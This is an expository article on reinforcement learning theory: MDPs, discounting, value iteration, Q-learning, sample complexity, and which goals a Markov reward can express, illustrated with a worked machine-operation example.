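# Known Rewards and Known Transitions: What Reinforcement Learning Assumes and What Happens When the Assumptions Fail

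## Markov decision processes: states, actions, transitions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each action brings an immediate reward and changes the situation the next action starts from. Almost all of its theory rests on a mathematical model called the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP assumes a known reward function, which assigns a number to what the decision maker gets, and a known transition model, which gives the probability of each situation an action could lead to. In practice, people have to specify or estimate both, and they can get either one wrong.

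The model comes from operations research in the 1950s. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied the model's central equation and motivated it with a factory machine that might produce a good item, produce a defective one or break down. Ronald Howard (2002) recalled in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* how a catalogue-mailing problem at the retailer Sears led him to policy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs that he published in 1960.

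### The parts of the model

An MDP consists of:

- a set of states, the situations the system can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition model T, where T(s' | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s' after action a in state s;
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the number earned by taking action a in state s (whether every goal fits into such a number is a separate question);
- a discount factor gamma, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

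At each time step, the decision maker, or agent, observes the state, picks an action, collects the reward and moves to a next state drawn according to the probabilities in T.

For example, a machine may be either working or broken. Every hour, its operator chooses to run it fast or slow. Running fast earns 2 but breaks the machine permanently with probability p. Running slow earns 1 and never breaks it. A broken machine earns 0 whatever the operator does.

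| State | Action | Reward | Chance of working next hour | Chance of being broken next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Fast | 2 | 1 − p | p |
| Working | Slow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reward column is R and the last two columns are T. The model assumes that the operator collects the 2 even in the hour of the breakdown. If a breakdown wiped out the hour's output, the reward would also depend on the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the usual fix, which is to replace such a reward with its average over the possible next states, here 2(1 − p). The optimal policies stay the same, but R now includes p, so what is wanted and what happens are less separate than the notation suggests.

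"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, treat this as a requirement on the state description more than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that still matters for the future. For the machine above, "working" is enough only because p never changes. If wear built up, so that a machine that had run fast for a hundred hours broke more easily than a new one, "working" would cover machines with different chances of breaking, and the modeller would have to add wear to the state. In Bellman's factory problem, breakdown probabilities depended on age, so his state recorded how many items the machine had produced since the last inspection of each part that could fail.

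A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Grand-Clément's notes prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some policy that fixes a single action for each state is optimal from every starting state, even compared with rules that use the whole history. The operator's choice matters only while the machine works, so there are only two such policies to compare, always fast and always slow.

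### Discounting and value

The comparison needs a single number for an endless stream of rewards. The standard one is the discounted return:

r₀ + gamma · r₁ + gamma² · r₂ + gamma³ · r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The value of a policy in a state is its expected discounted return from that state. If gamma is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it comes an hour from now and as about 0.35 when it comes ten hours from now.

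Always running slow earns 1 every hour, so its value in the working state is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

For always running fast, call the value F. The operator earns 2 now. With probability 1 − p the machine still works an hour later and is worth F again, discounted by 0.9. With probability p it is broken and worth nothing. So

F = 2 + 0.9(1 − p)F,

and collecting the F terms gives

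F = 2/(0.1 + 0.9p).

Running fast is better than running slow when its value, 2/(0.1 + 0.9p), exceeds 10, which happens when p is below 1/9. At p = 0.05, running fast is worth 2/0.145 ≈ 13.79, so the operator should run fast. At p = 0.2, it is worth only 7.14, so running slow is better.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish two cases in which the discount factor gamma is part of the problem itself. The arithmetic is the same in both. In the first, gamma expresses a preference for earlier rewards, as an interest rate does; the corresponding rate is (1 − gamma)/gamma, or about 11% per step for gamma = 0.9. In the second, 1 − gamma is the constant chance that the whole process ends at any given step for outside reasons, such as someone switching off a robot.

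The effective horizon, 1/(1 − gamma), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the value. It is also easiest to understand when 1 − gamma is read as the chance that the process ends at each step. If gamma = 0.9, that chance is 0.1 and the process lasts 10 steps on average. The horizon is not a sharp cutoff, since with a constant reward about 35% of the value still lies beyond the tenth step. The thesis *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) even calls it a mistake to treat discounted problems as having an infinite horizon.

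On this reading, the two machine policies differ in how long the earning lasts. Running slow earns 1 an hour for an expected 10 hours. Running fast at p = 0.05 earns 2 an hour, but the process continues only if neither the outside ending nor a breakdown occurs, which has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 each hour. The expected duration is therefore 1/0.145 = 6.9 hours, which gives the same total of 13.79 as before. The breakdown risk could not simply be included in gamma, because gamma is the same for every state and action, while breakdowns happen only when the machine runs fast. Dewanto and Gallagher give the same warning about endings that depend on the agent's actions.

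In many problems nothing determines gamma, so somebody has to pick it, and the choice can change which policy is best. Running the machine fast is best when p < (1 − gamma)/gamma. Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers this threshold from 1/9 to 1/99. With p still at 0.05, running fast is now worth 33.6 and running slow 100, so running slow becomes the better choice. The change happens at gamma = 1/1.05, about 0.952, and above that point slow stays best however close gamma gets to 1. A policy that stays optimal as gamma approaches 1 is called Blackwell optimal, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that every finite MDP has one. They favour dropping the discount where the problem does not supply it and maximising the average reward per step instead. By that measure, always running fast is worth 0 for any p above zero, because the machine eventually breaks and earns nothing afterwards.

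Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one, measured by the true rewards and transitions. At gamma = 0.9 and p = 0.05, an operator who always runs slow has a regret of 13.79 − 10 = 3.79 in the working state. If p rises to 0.2, always running slow has no regret, and an operator who always runs fast has a regret of 10 − 7.14 = 2.86. Regret in the broken state is zero under any policy. Grand-Clément calls a policy "epsilon-optimal" if its regret is at most epsilon.

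### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Comparing policies one by one works when there are two of them. Twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million fixed policies. The way round this is a fact about the best policy: its value in a state is the largest available sum of the reward now and the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Writing V(s) for the optimal value of state s, this is the Bellman optimality equation:

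V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + gamma · Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s') ],

where the sum runs over all next states s'. There is one such equation for every state, and V appears on both sides. Bellman's 1957 version had no discount factor. It counted stages, so that the value with N stages to go came from the values with N − 1 to go.

Value iteration turns the equation into a procedure:

1. Start with any guess for V, for example 0 in every state.
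2. In each state, work out the bracket for every action using the current guess, and keep the largest result.
3. Make these results the new guess and repeat, until a sweep through the states changes almost nothing.
4. In each state, choose the action with the largest bracket.

For the machine the broken state stays at 0 throughout, so only the working state needs following. With p = 0.05 and a first guess of 0, the first sweep compares 2 for fast with 1 for slow and keeps 2. The second compares 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 2 = 3.71 with 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.80 and keeps 3.71. Further sweeps go on in the same way:

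| Sweep | Bracket for fast | Bracket for slow | New value of the working state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 2.80 | 3.71 |
| 3 | 5.17 | 4.34 | 5.17 |
| 10 | 10.91 | 10.38 | 10.91 |
| Limit | 13.79 | 13.41 | 13.79 |

The limit agrees with the formula for F. The 13.41 beside it is the value of running slow for one hour and fast from then on, so it is much closer to 13.79 than 10, the value of always running slow, is.

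The value after k sweeps is the most the operator can expect from a job that stops after k hours. This explains why, at p = 0.2, fast has the higher value in each of the first five sweeps, since there is little reason to spare a machine with only a few hours left to run. At the sixth sweep slow has the higher value, 6.18 against 6.15, and it stays higher from then on. Stopping the calculation after five sweeps would therefore give the wrong policy even though the inputs were correct.

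The sweeps converge because each one shrinks the gap between any two guesses for V. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most gamma · d after one sweep, since each bracket only averages the old values and multiplies them by gamma, and taking a maximum cannot widen the gap. Every sweep therefore multiplies the worst error by at most gamma, and only one V can satisfy the equation. Grand-Clément derives a stopping test from this. If a sweep changes no value by more than epsilon · (1 − gamma), the values going into that sweep were within epsilon of the solution, and a policy chosen from them has a regret of at most 2 · epsilon · gamma/(1 − gamma). For epsilon = 0.01, value iteration on the machine at p = 0.05 meets this test on the fiftieth sweep, and the guaranteed regret is at most 0.18, or eighteen times epsilon. Both the regret bound and the number of sweeps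 grow with the effective horizon, so they are larger when gamma is near 1.

All of these guarantees are about solving the equation for a given T and R. In the machine calculation, the 2, the 1 and the 0 came from R, and the 0.05 and 0.95 came from T. If gamma stands for a chance of ending, the 0.9 is also a claim about transitions. No step of value iteration uses data from an actual machine. With p = 0.05, it settles at 13.79, passes the stopping test and returns "fast", whether the real machine breaks one hour in twenty or one hour in five. An error in T or R carries over into the answer, and more sweeps do not remove it. Methods that learn from samples of experience also need a source for these numbers, but they get them from the world instead of from a modeller.

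Howard's catalogue problem already depended on this. His model had about 50 customer states, the rewards were profit margins less the cost of the catalogues, and the transition probabilities came from special runs of the firm's Addressograph mailing system. According to Howard, those records made the approach feasible. The computed policy was expected to raise profit by a few percent, or several million dollars a year, and Sears checked it on a closely monitored group of customers before applying it to the rest.

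## What planning and learning algorithms need to be given

Howard could fill in T and R from company data, but most people who apply reinforcement learning have less to go on. Whether a transition model or a reward function counts as "known" depends on the access a learner has to it, and four kinds of access are common:

- A written function: a program can look up T(s' | s, a) or R(s, a) for any state and action.
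- A simulator: the program can pick any state and action, as often as it likes, and gets back a next state drawn from T.
- Interaction: the learner acts, observes the next state and the reward, and has to carry on from there.
- Recorded data: somebody else acted, and the learner cannot add to the record.

In the machine example, a written function would be a data sheet that gives p = 0.2. A simulator would be a program that can start every trial with a working machine. Interaction would mean running one real machine, which stays broken once it breaks. Recorded data might be a log from last year, when the operator may never have run the machine fast.

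*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory around simulators, interaction and recorded data. It treats the simulator as the idealised case because it removes the problem of reaching the states worth learning about. Engineers often write the reward R themselves and leave the learner to find out the transitions T, so the two do not have to be known in the same way.

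### Planning from written functions

The two standard dynamic programming methods, value iteration and policy iteration, need T and R as explicit functions because every step averages over all possible next states. Policy iteration starts with a policy, computes its exact value, and then switches to the action that maximizes the bracketed expression in the Bellman equation for each state.

Suppose the method starts with the policy of always running fast, which is worth 7.14 at p = 0.2. Running slow for one hour and fast afterwards is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.14 = 7.43, so the method switches to always running slow, which is worth 10. Running fast for one hour and slow afterwards is worth only 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 9.2, so the method keeps the slow policy and stops.

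For both methods, the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states. But the work in each round grows with the number of states, which makes both methods impractical for chess, even though its rules are short.

### Estimating the functions by counting

Model-based learning fills in the missing tables from data and then plans as if they were correct. With a small number of states the estimates are simple, and Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give them as

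T̂(s' | s, a) = (times a in s led to s') / (times a was the action in s),

with R̂(s, a) as the average reward received after a in s. They add that in many cases the reward is already written down, so learning the model mostly means learning T.

Small samples can give the wrong policy. At p = 0.2, ten simulated fast hours pass without a breakdown 10.7% of the time, which makes the estimate p̂ zero. A planner using this estimate values always running fast at 20, when the true value is 7.14. Exactly one breakdown occurs 26.8% of the time and gives p̂ = 0.1, which is still below the threshold of 1/9, so the planner again chooses fast. With ten hours of data, it therefore picks the wrong policy 37.6% of the time. This falls to 4.8% with 50 simulated fast hours and 1.3% with 100.

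Counting gives no estimate for an action that nobody has tried, so the programmer has to choose a default, and that choice can decide the policy. For example, a log might contain only slow hours. One default in the survey by Luo and colleagues makes all next states equally likely and sets the reward to the lowest possible value. Under this default, running fast has a one-half chance of causing a breakdown and earns nothing, so the planner keeps the machine slow. R-MAX, an algorithm from 2002, uses the opposite default. Until the learner has tried an action K times in a state, R-MAX treats that action as earning the highest possible reward and leaving the state unchanged. Running fast then appears to be worth 20, so the planner chooses it.

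R-MAX is deliberately optimistic so that the learner tries things. This works if the learner can start again after a bad outcome, and the guarantee that Luo and colleagues quote for R-MAX counts separate runs, or episodes. On a single machine with p = 0.2 and K = 10, the trial hours alone have an 89.3% chance of breaking the machine. If it survives them, p̂ is zero and R-MAX keeps running it fast.

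### Learning without a transition model

Model-free methods learn values or policies directly from experience. The best-known one is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the Bellman bracket: the value of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s', the learner updates one entry:

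Q(s, a) ← (1 − eta) · Q(s, a) + eta · [ r + gamma · max over a' of Q(s', a') ].

The learning rate eta, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

The formula does not contain T, but T affects the estimates through how often each next state occurs. Suppose p = 0.2, eta is 0.1, and the estimates for the working state are already correct, at 10 for slow and 9.2 for fast. A fast hour without a breakdown has a target of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and raises the estimate for fast to 9.38. A breakdown has a target of 2 and lowers it to 8.48. Since four in five fast hours pass without a breakdown, the average is 0.8 × 9.38 + 0.2 × 8.48 = 9.2, so the estimate stays correct on average without the learner ever computing p.

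In a finite MDP with bounded rewards, the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under two conditions:

- The learner updates every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

A learning rate of 1/n at the nth update of an entry meets the second condition. The infinite sum of the rates lets the estimate move away from any starting guess, and the finite sum of their squares makes the effect of noise shrink to zero.

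The first condition is harder to meet outside a simulator. Chen and colleagues give a bound on the amount of data needed to learn from a single stream of experience. The bound grows as 1/μ, where μ is the long-run share of time spent on the rarest combination of state and action. A single machine that the operator sometimes runs fast eventually breaks for good, so its long-run share of hours in the working state is zero. The bound is then infinite, which is correct because the machine produces no more data about the working state after it breaks.

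Policy gradient methods do not need values for every state and action. They start with a policy π that depends on adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and change θ in the direction that raises the expected return. This looks as if it should require T, since the return depends on where the actions lead. To see why it does not, write the probability of a whole run as a product:

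P(run) = P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The T terms in that sum do not depend on θ, so they vanish when we differentiate. If J is the expected return and G the return of one run, what remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where the sum is over the steps of the run. The learner can estimate the right-hand side by running the policy many times and averaging. Actions from runs with high returns become more likely.

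*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) calls these methods the workhorse of deep reinforcement learning, but notes that the existing guarantees hold only when the data already cover the relevant states. For example, if the policy collecting the data runs the machine fast only one hour in a thousand, the algorithm will learn very slowly that fast is better at p = 0.05.

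### What model-free learning still takes for granted

Model-free learning removes the need for a formula for T, but it still assumes, among other things, that the reward received is the right one. If the meter on the machine credits 2 for an hour of defective output, Q-learning converges to the optimal policy for the meter's rewards. More experience does not help, because the meter is the learner's only source of information about what is wanted.

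The learner also has to observe the whole state, including any wear that affects breakdowns (planning with hidden states is possible, but much harder).

The dynamics must also stay fixed. Suppose that p rises from 0.05 to 0.2 after a thousand updates with learning rates of 1/n. Each new hour then moves the estimate by at most a thousandth of the gap to its target, so the estimates mostly reflect the machine's old behavior for a long time. A constant learning rate adapts faster, but the estimates never fully converge.

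Finally, the learner has to be able to make mistakes repeatedly. Q-learning discovers that breakdowns are expensive from the breakdowns that occur during training, and a policy gradient method needs bad runs to compare with good ones. In a simulator these failures only take computing time, but a learner cannot be trained this way on a factory's only machine.

### How many samples are enough

Sample complexity is the number of samples a method needs to find a good policy with high probability. The standard result is for a simulator, with R known and T unknown. Draw the same number of samples for every state and action, estimate T by counting, and solve the estimated MDP. For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the policy has a regret of at most epsilon in every state, with probability at least 1 − delta, if the total number of samples is of the order of

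SA · log(SA/delta) / ((1 − gamma)³ · epsilon²).

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved a bound of this form for estimating the optimal action values. Bounds for finding a good policy from small samples came later. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved one for every useful sample size, from about SA/(1 − gamma) upwards, up to logarithmic factors and with slightly modified algorithms. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved the formula above for the plain method. After finding gaps in an earlier proof, they also proved a matching lower bound for methods that fix their sample sizes in advance. Choosing samples adaptively could save at most a logarithmic factor.

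Halving the tolerated regret takes four times as many samples. For a fixed tolerated regret, the number of samples grows with the cube of the effective horizon. But the largest possible value, 1/(1 − gamma), also grows with the horizon. If the tolerated regret is a fixed share of that value, two of the three horizon factors cancel, and a horizon ten times as long takes about ten times the data.

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, T has ten million entries, but the formula grows only with SA, the 10,000 combinations of state and action. It can grow this slowly because the planner does not need each probability separately. For each state and action, it needs only the average value of the next state, a single number that is much easier to estimate. Chen and colleagues make the same point about evaluating a fixed policy, which can succeed with far too little data to estimate T accurately.

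These worst-case guarantees can be far too pessimistic for a particular problem. With the constants in Zurek and Chen's theorem, guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 on the machine with 95% probability takes about 39 million samples for each state and action, whereas the direct calculation above gave 50 fast hours at p = 0.2.

Q-learning saves memory by storing SA numbers instead of S²A, but it needs more data. Its bound has a fourth factor of 1/(1 − gamma), which makes it about a hundred times larger at gamma = 0.99, ignoring logarithms. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that Q-learning with the usual learning rates can't avoid this factor, even in an MDP with four states and two actions. The usual explanation is that each update takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, and passes the excess on to earlier states.

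All this theory takes the reward as given. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) explains why this doesn't worry theorists. A learner that visits every important state and action often enough to plan well has also seen enough rewards to estimate R. This argument holds if the observed rewards are the true ones, but it doesn't address cases where the reward signal measures the wrong thing.

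### Learning the transitions before the reward

Jin and colleagues separate the two functions completely. In the first phase, the learner explores for a number of episodes and observes states and actions but no rewards. In the second, it receives a reward function and has to produce a near-optimal policy from the data it already has. An adversary who wants to expose gaps in the data may choose the reward, so the learner has to explore in a way that prepares it for any reward. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives the practical motivation, which is that people design rewards by hand, often get them wrong at first, and end up training for one reward after another.

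Without a reward, the learner needs another way to choose actions. The algorithm in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) creates a temporary reward that is larger where its estimates are more uncertain. This leads the learner to explore parts of the problem it has seen little of.

For the machine, reward-free exploration means estimating p from a supply of test machines before anyone sets a price on the output. If a slow hour earns 1 and a fast hour earns f, running fast is better when f exceeds 1 + 9p, which is 2.8 at p = 0.2. The planner therefore chooses slow at f = 2. If the price of rush orders later raises f to 3, it switches to fast without another test. Q-learning stores values that combine rewards and transitions, so those values become out of date when the reward changes.

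### Which part is known in practice

| Case | Transition model | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Known: the rules fix the position after each move | Known: win, draw or loss |
| Robot | Uncertain: friction, wear, terrain | Written by the designers |
| Text generation by a language model | Known exactly: the new text is the old text plus one token | Uncertain: how good the answer is |
| Medical treatment | Uncertain: how the patient will respond | Uncertain: how to weigh survival, side effects and later health |

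The rules of chess do not determine the opponent's replies, so programs assume that the opponent plays strongly or they play against themselves. Foster and Rakhlin use the robot and the doctor as their standard examples of learners in an unknown environment. The doctor is in a worse position than the robot because patients are not available for unlimited trials, and a doctor treating sepsis, for instance, sees only the effect of the treatment given.

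For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. While the model is only writing, the transitions don't need to be learned, and the difficulty is all in the reward. When it calls a search engine, runs a program or waits for a user's reply, the next state includes text the model didn't write, so the transitions become uncertain too.

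## Which goals a reward function can express

The methods described so far maximise a given reward function, so they are only useful for goals that a reward function can express. (Writing the wrong reward function for a goal that has a right one is a separate problem.) The reward hypothesis holds that a reward function can express every goal. In the version credited to Richard Sutton (2004) and Michael Littman (2017), "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

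Nobody can prove or refute the hypothesis without defining what a goal is. Some researchers define a goal as a person's preferences among outcomes, and others as their preferences among policies.

### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because outcomes are uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, in which each of several histories has some probability. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some length of history onwards, the lottery it produces is always at least as good. On these definitions, they prove that a reward function expresses a goal exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

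- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be compared violates this.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, it stays better when the same third lottery C replaces each of them with the same probability.
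- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal gamma-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor gamma between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the histories.

All but the last are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms from the 1940s. They guarantee a utility u, a number for each history, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This makes the hypothesis trivially true, since a designer could set the reward at each step to the resulting change in u. But this reward may depend on the whole history, while R(s, a) depends only on the current state and action.

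Temporal gamma-indifference removes the dependence. For a step t followed by history A or history B, it amounts to

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = gamma(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. Then

u(t, A) = r(t) + gamma(t) · u(A).

Applying this equation repeatedly with a constant gamma below 1 gives the discounted return. With gamma equal to 1, it gives the total or average reward. Gamma can also vary from step to step, which lets it represent the breakdown risk that a constant gamma could not, with a discount of 0 once the machine is broken.

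A person can check the axiom by comparing lotteries, without assigning numbers to histories. For example, when gamma = 0.9, the axiom requires indifference between the following two lotteries. The first gives a slow hour and then a fast one with probability 10/19, and otherwise a single slow hour. The second gives two slow hours with probability 10/19, and otherwise a single fast hour. With the machine's rewards of 2 for a fast hour and 1 for a slow hour, both lotteries are worth about 1.95.

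*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had used the simpler axiom that past events never change a preference between two continuations. This axiom leads to the same equation, except that gamma may exceed 1.

On this account, the numbers in a reward function only record existing preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that rank all policies the same way express the same goal.

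### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from a particular environment and asked what a designer might want from an agent in it. They considered three notions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all have a higher value than every other policy;
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked;
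- a similar ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues proved that each notion of a task includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states.

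For example, suppose a machine alternates between day and night shifts and must run fast in exactly one of the two kinds of shift, no matter which. Let d be the extra reward for running fast instead of slow by day, and n the extra reward by night. If gamma = 0.9 and the first shift is a day shift, the discounted number of day shifts is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and the discounted number of night shifts is 4.74.

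| Day | Night | Acceptable | Value relative to always slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | No | 0 |
| Fast | Slow | Yes | 5.26d |
| Slow | Fast | Yes | 4.74n |
| Fast | Fast | No | 5.26d + 4.74n |

For both acceptable policies to beat always slow, d and n must be positive. But then always fast beats them both.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to temporal gamma-indifference. A fast night is better than a slow one after a slow day, but worse after a fast day. The axiom rules out this reversal because multiplying a difference by gamma can shrink it but can't change its sign.

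A single policy is much easier to express. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that fixes one action for each state is optimal under some reward function. A reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other is enough. But to write that function, the designer must already know the right policy. Skalse and Abate also argue that the ranking of the other policies matters, because a learner rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment.

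Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works like this:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute the expected discounted number of visits to each state and action.
2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. The value of a policy is the sum of its visits times the rewards, so it is linear in the unknowns. Require equal values for all acceptable policies, and values lower by at least epsilon for the others.
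4. Find the largest possible epsilon by linear programming. If it is positive, the solution is a suitable reward function. If not, none exists.

Checking single changes is enough because some single change improves any policy that is not optimal, which is also why policy iteration works. For the two shifts, the largest epsilon is 0, so the algorithm correctly reports a failure. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. A version of the problem is NP-hard if the designer may use only a finite list of reward values.

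The algorithm needs T because the visits depend on it. The algorithm can also search for one reward that works in several environments, but Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each environment without having one that works in all of them. A designer who knows exactly what the task is but is unsure about T may therefore be unable to choose R.

One experiment measured how common these failures are, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the inexpressible share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not limited to contrived tasks, but people's actual goals are not random sets of policies, so the percentages are little guide to how often failures occur in practice.

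### Limits, priorities and risk

Many practical goals have the form "as much output as possible, with at most this much risk". A constrained MDP can express such a goal with several reward functions, one to maximise and others that limit which policies are allowed. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) presents constrained MDPs as a challenge to the hypothesis, on the grounds that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives.

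Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence. If the machine runs for one hour at p = 0.2 and the chance of a breakdown must not exceed 10%, running slow is better because running fast exceeds the limit. If a coin toss first decides whether the machine runs at all, planning to run slow gives an expected output of 0.5 with no risk, and planning to run fast gives 1 with a 10% risk. Both plans are within the limit, so fast is now better.

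A penalty for breakdowns doesn't fully solve this. The best allowed policy for the single hour is to run fast with probability one half, which earns 1.5 on average and just meets the limit. If the designer deducts 5 for a breakdown, running fast and running slow are both worth 1, so this policy is optimal, but so is always running fast, which breaks the limit. With any other penalty, randomising is not optimal.

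Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when a goal ranks policies by several reward functions, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if it is a weighted sum of those functions. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express the goals of maximising the worst of several objectives, maximising the number that reach a threshold, or putting one objective strictly before another.

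Strict priority also violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies goals on which any increase in the chance of an unsafe outcome outweighs any other gain. Suppose running the machine fast for an hour earns 1 more than running it slow but raises the chance of a breakdown by p. The breakdown penalty must then exceed 1/p to deter running it fast. This threshold is 20 at p = 0.05 and 1,000 at p = 0.001. A designer who knows p can set a large enough penalty, but no finite penalty works for every p > 0.

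Without the continuity axiom, the reward becomes a list of numbers, and the agent compares policies by the first number and uses later ones only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if every number on the list is discounted, some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs may have no such policy.

Markov rewards also have trouble expressing aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher mean. Economists model this with a concave utility, such as the square root of the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if gamma is at least 0.5 and any of the standard concave functions is applied to a reward's return, no Markov reward has the result as its return. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned,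 and the current state may not include that.

### Other ways to specify a goal

Some goals depend on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes an office robot that earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three errands, but only in the right order. A reward machine handles this with a small set of memory states that record progress and determine which rewards are available.

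Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying a goal. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first could express every ranking of policies that the second could. Four of the 17 are:

| Method | Score of a policy | Example of a goal it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Expected discounted return | Run fast in exactly one shift |
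| Reward machine | The same, with rewards that also depend on a finite memory | Treat every policy that ever runs fast as equally bad |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical statement about the whole run is true | Strictly rank three fixed policies when nothing is random |
| Limit average | Long-run average reward per step | Prefer one policy only for its first few hours |

The original machine shows why the limit average can express something that a reward machine can't. The average reward is 1 if the operator never runs fast, but 0 if the operator runs fast with any fixed probability above zero, however small. A reward machine can't produce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy can only change its score slightly.

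No method is clearly best, even when the comparison includes the other methods. One of these applies a nonlinear function to the expected return, so it can express the goal of reaching an outcome with at least 50% probability, with no preference for a higher probability. The most general methods rank policies directly, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise for such rankings in general, and they leave open how to balance expressiveness against practicality. Abel and Ho suggest that the field settled on Markov rewards largely because dynamic programming works with them.

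### Adding memory to the state

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that the state in these counterexamples records too little. The shift problem disappears if the night state records what the machine did by day. The designer can then give a reward of 1 each night the machine does the opposite, so both acceptable policies have a value of 4.74 and the other two have a value of 0. The square-root goal can be expressed in a similar way, by including the running total in the state. Ignoring discounting, the reward for a step that raises the total from x to y can be √y − √x. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66.

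Moving the relevant history into the state gives the same history-dependent reward that follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it cannot fully express goals that violate those axioms. For example, a limit on the probability that a machine breaks down applies across all its possible runs, and the record of a single run does not contain that probability.

Variance penalties are a harder case. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. With a large enough penalty on variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, and they propose adding the first reward to the state so that it can. But a variance penalty also violates independence, and adding the first reward to the state does not fix that. If the penalty is three times the variance, a certain 2 is better than a certain 1, but a half chance of 2 scores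 −2, which is worse than the −0.25 for a half chance of 1.

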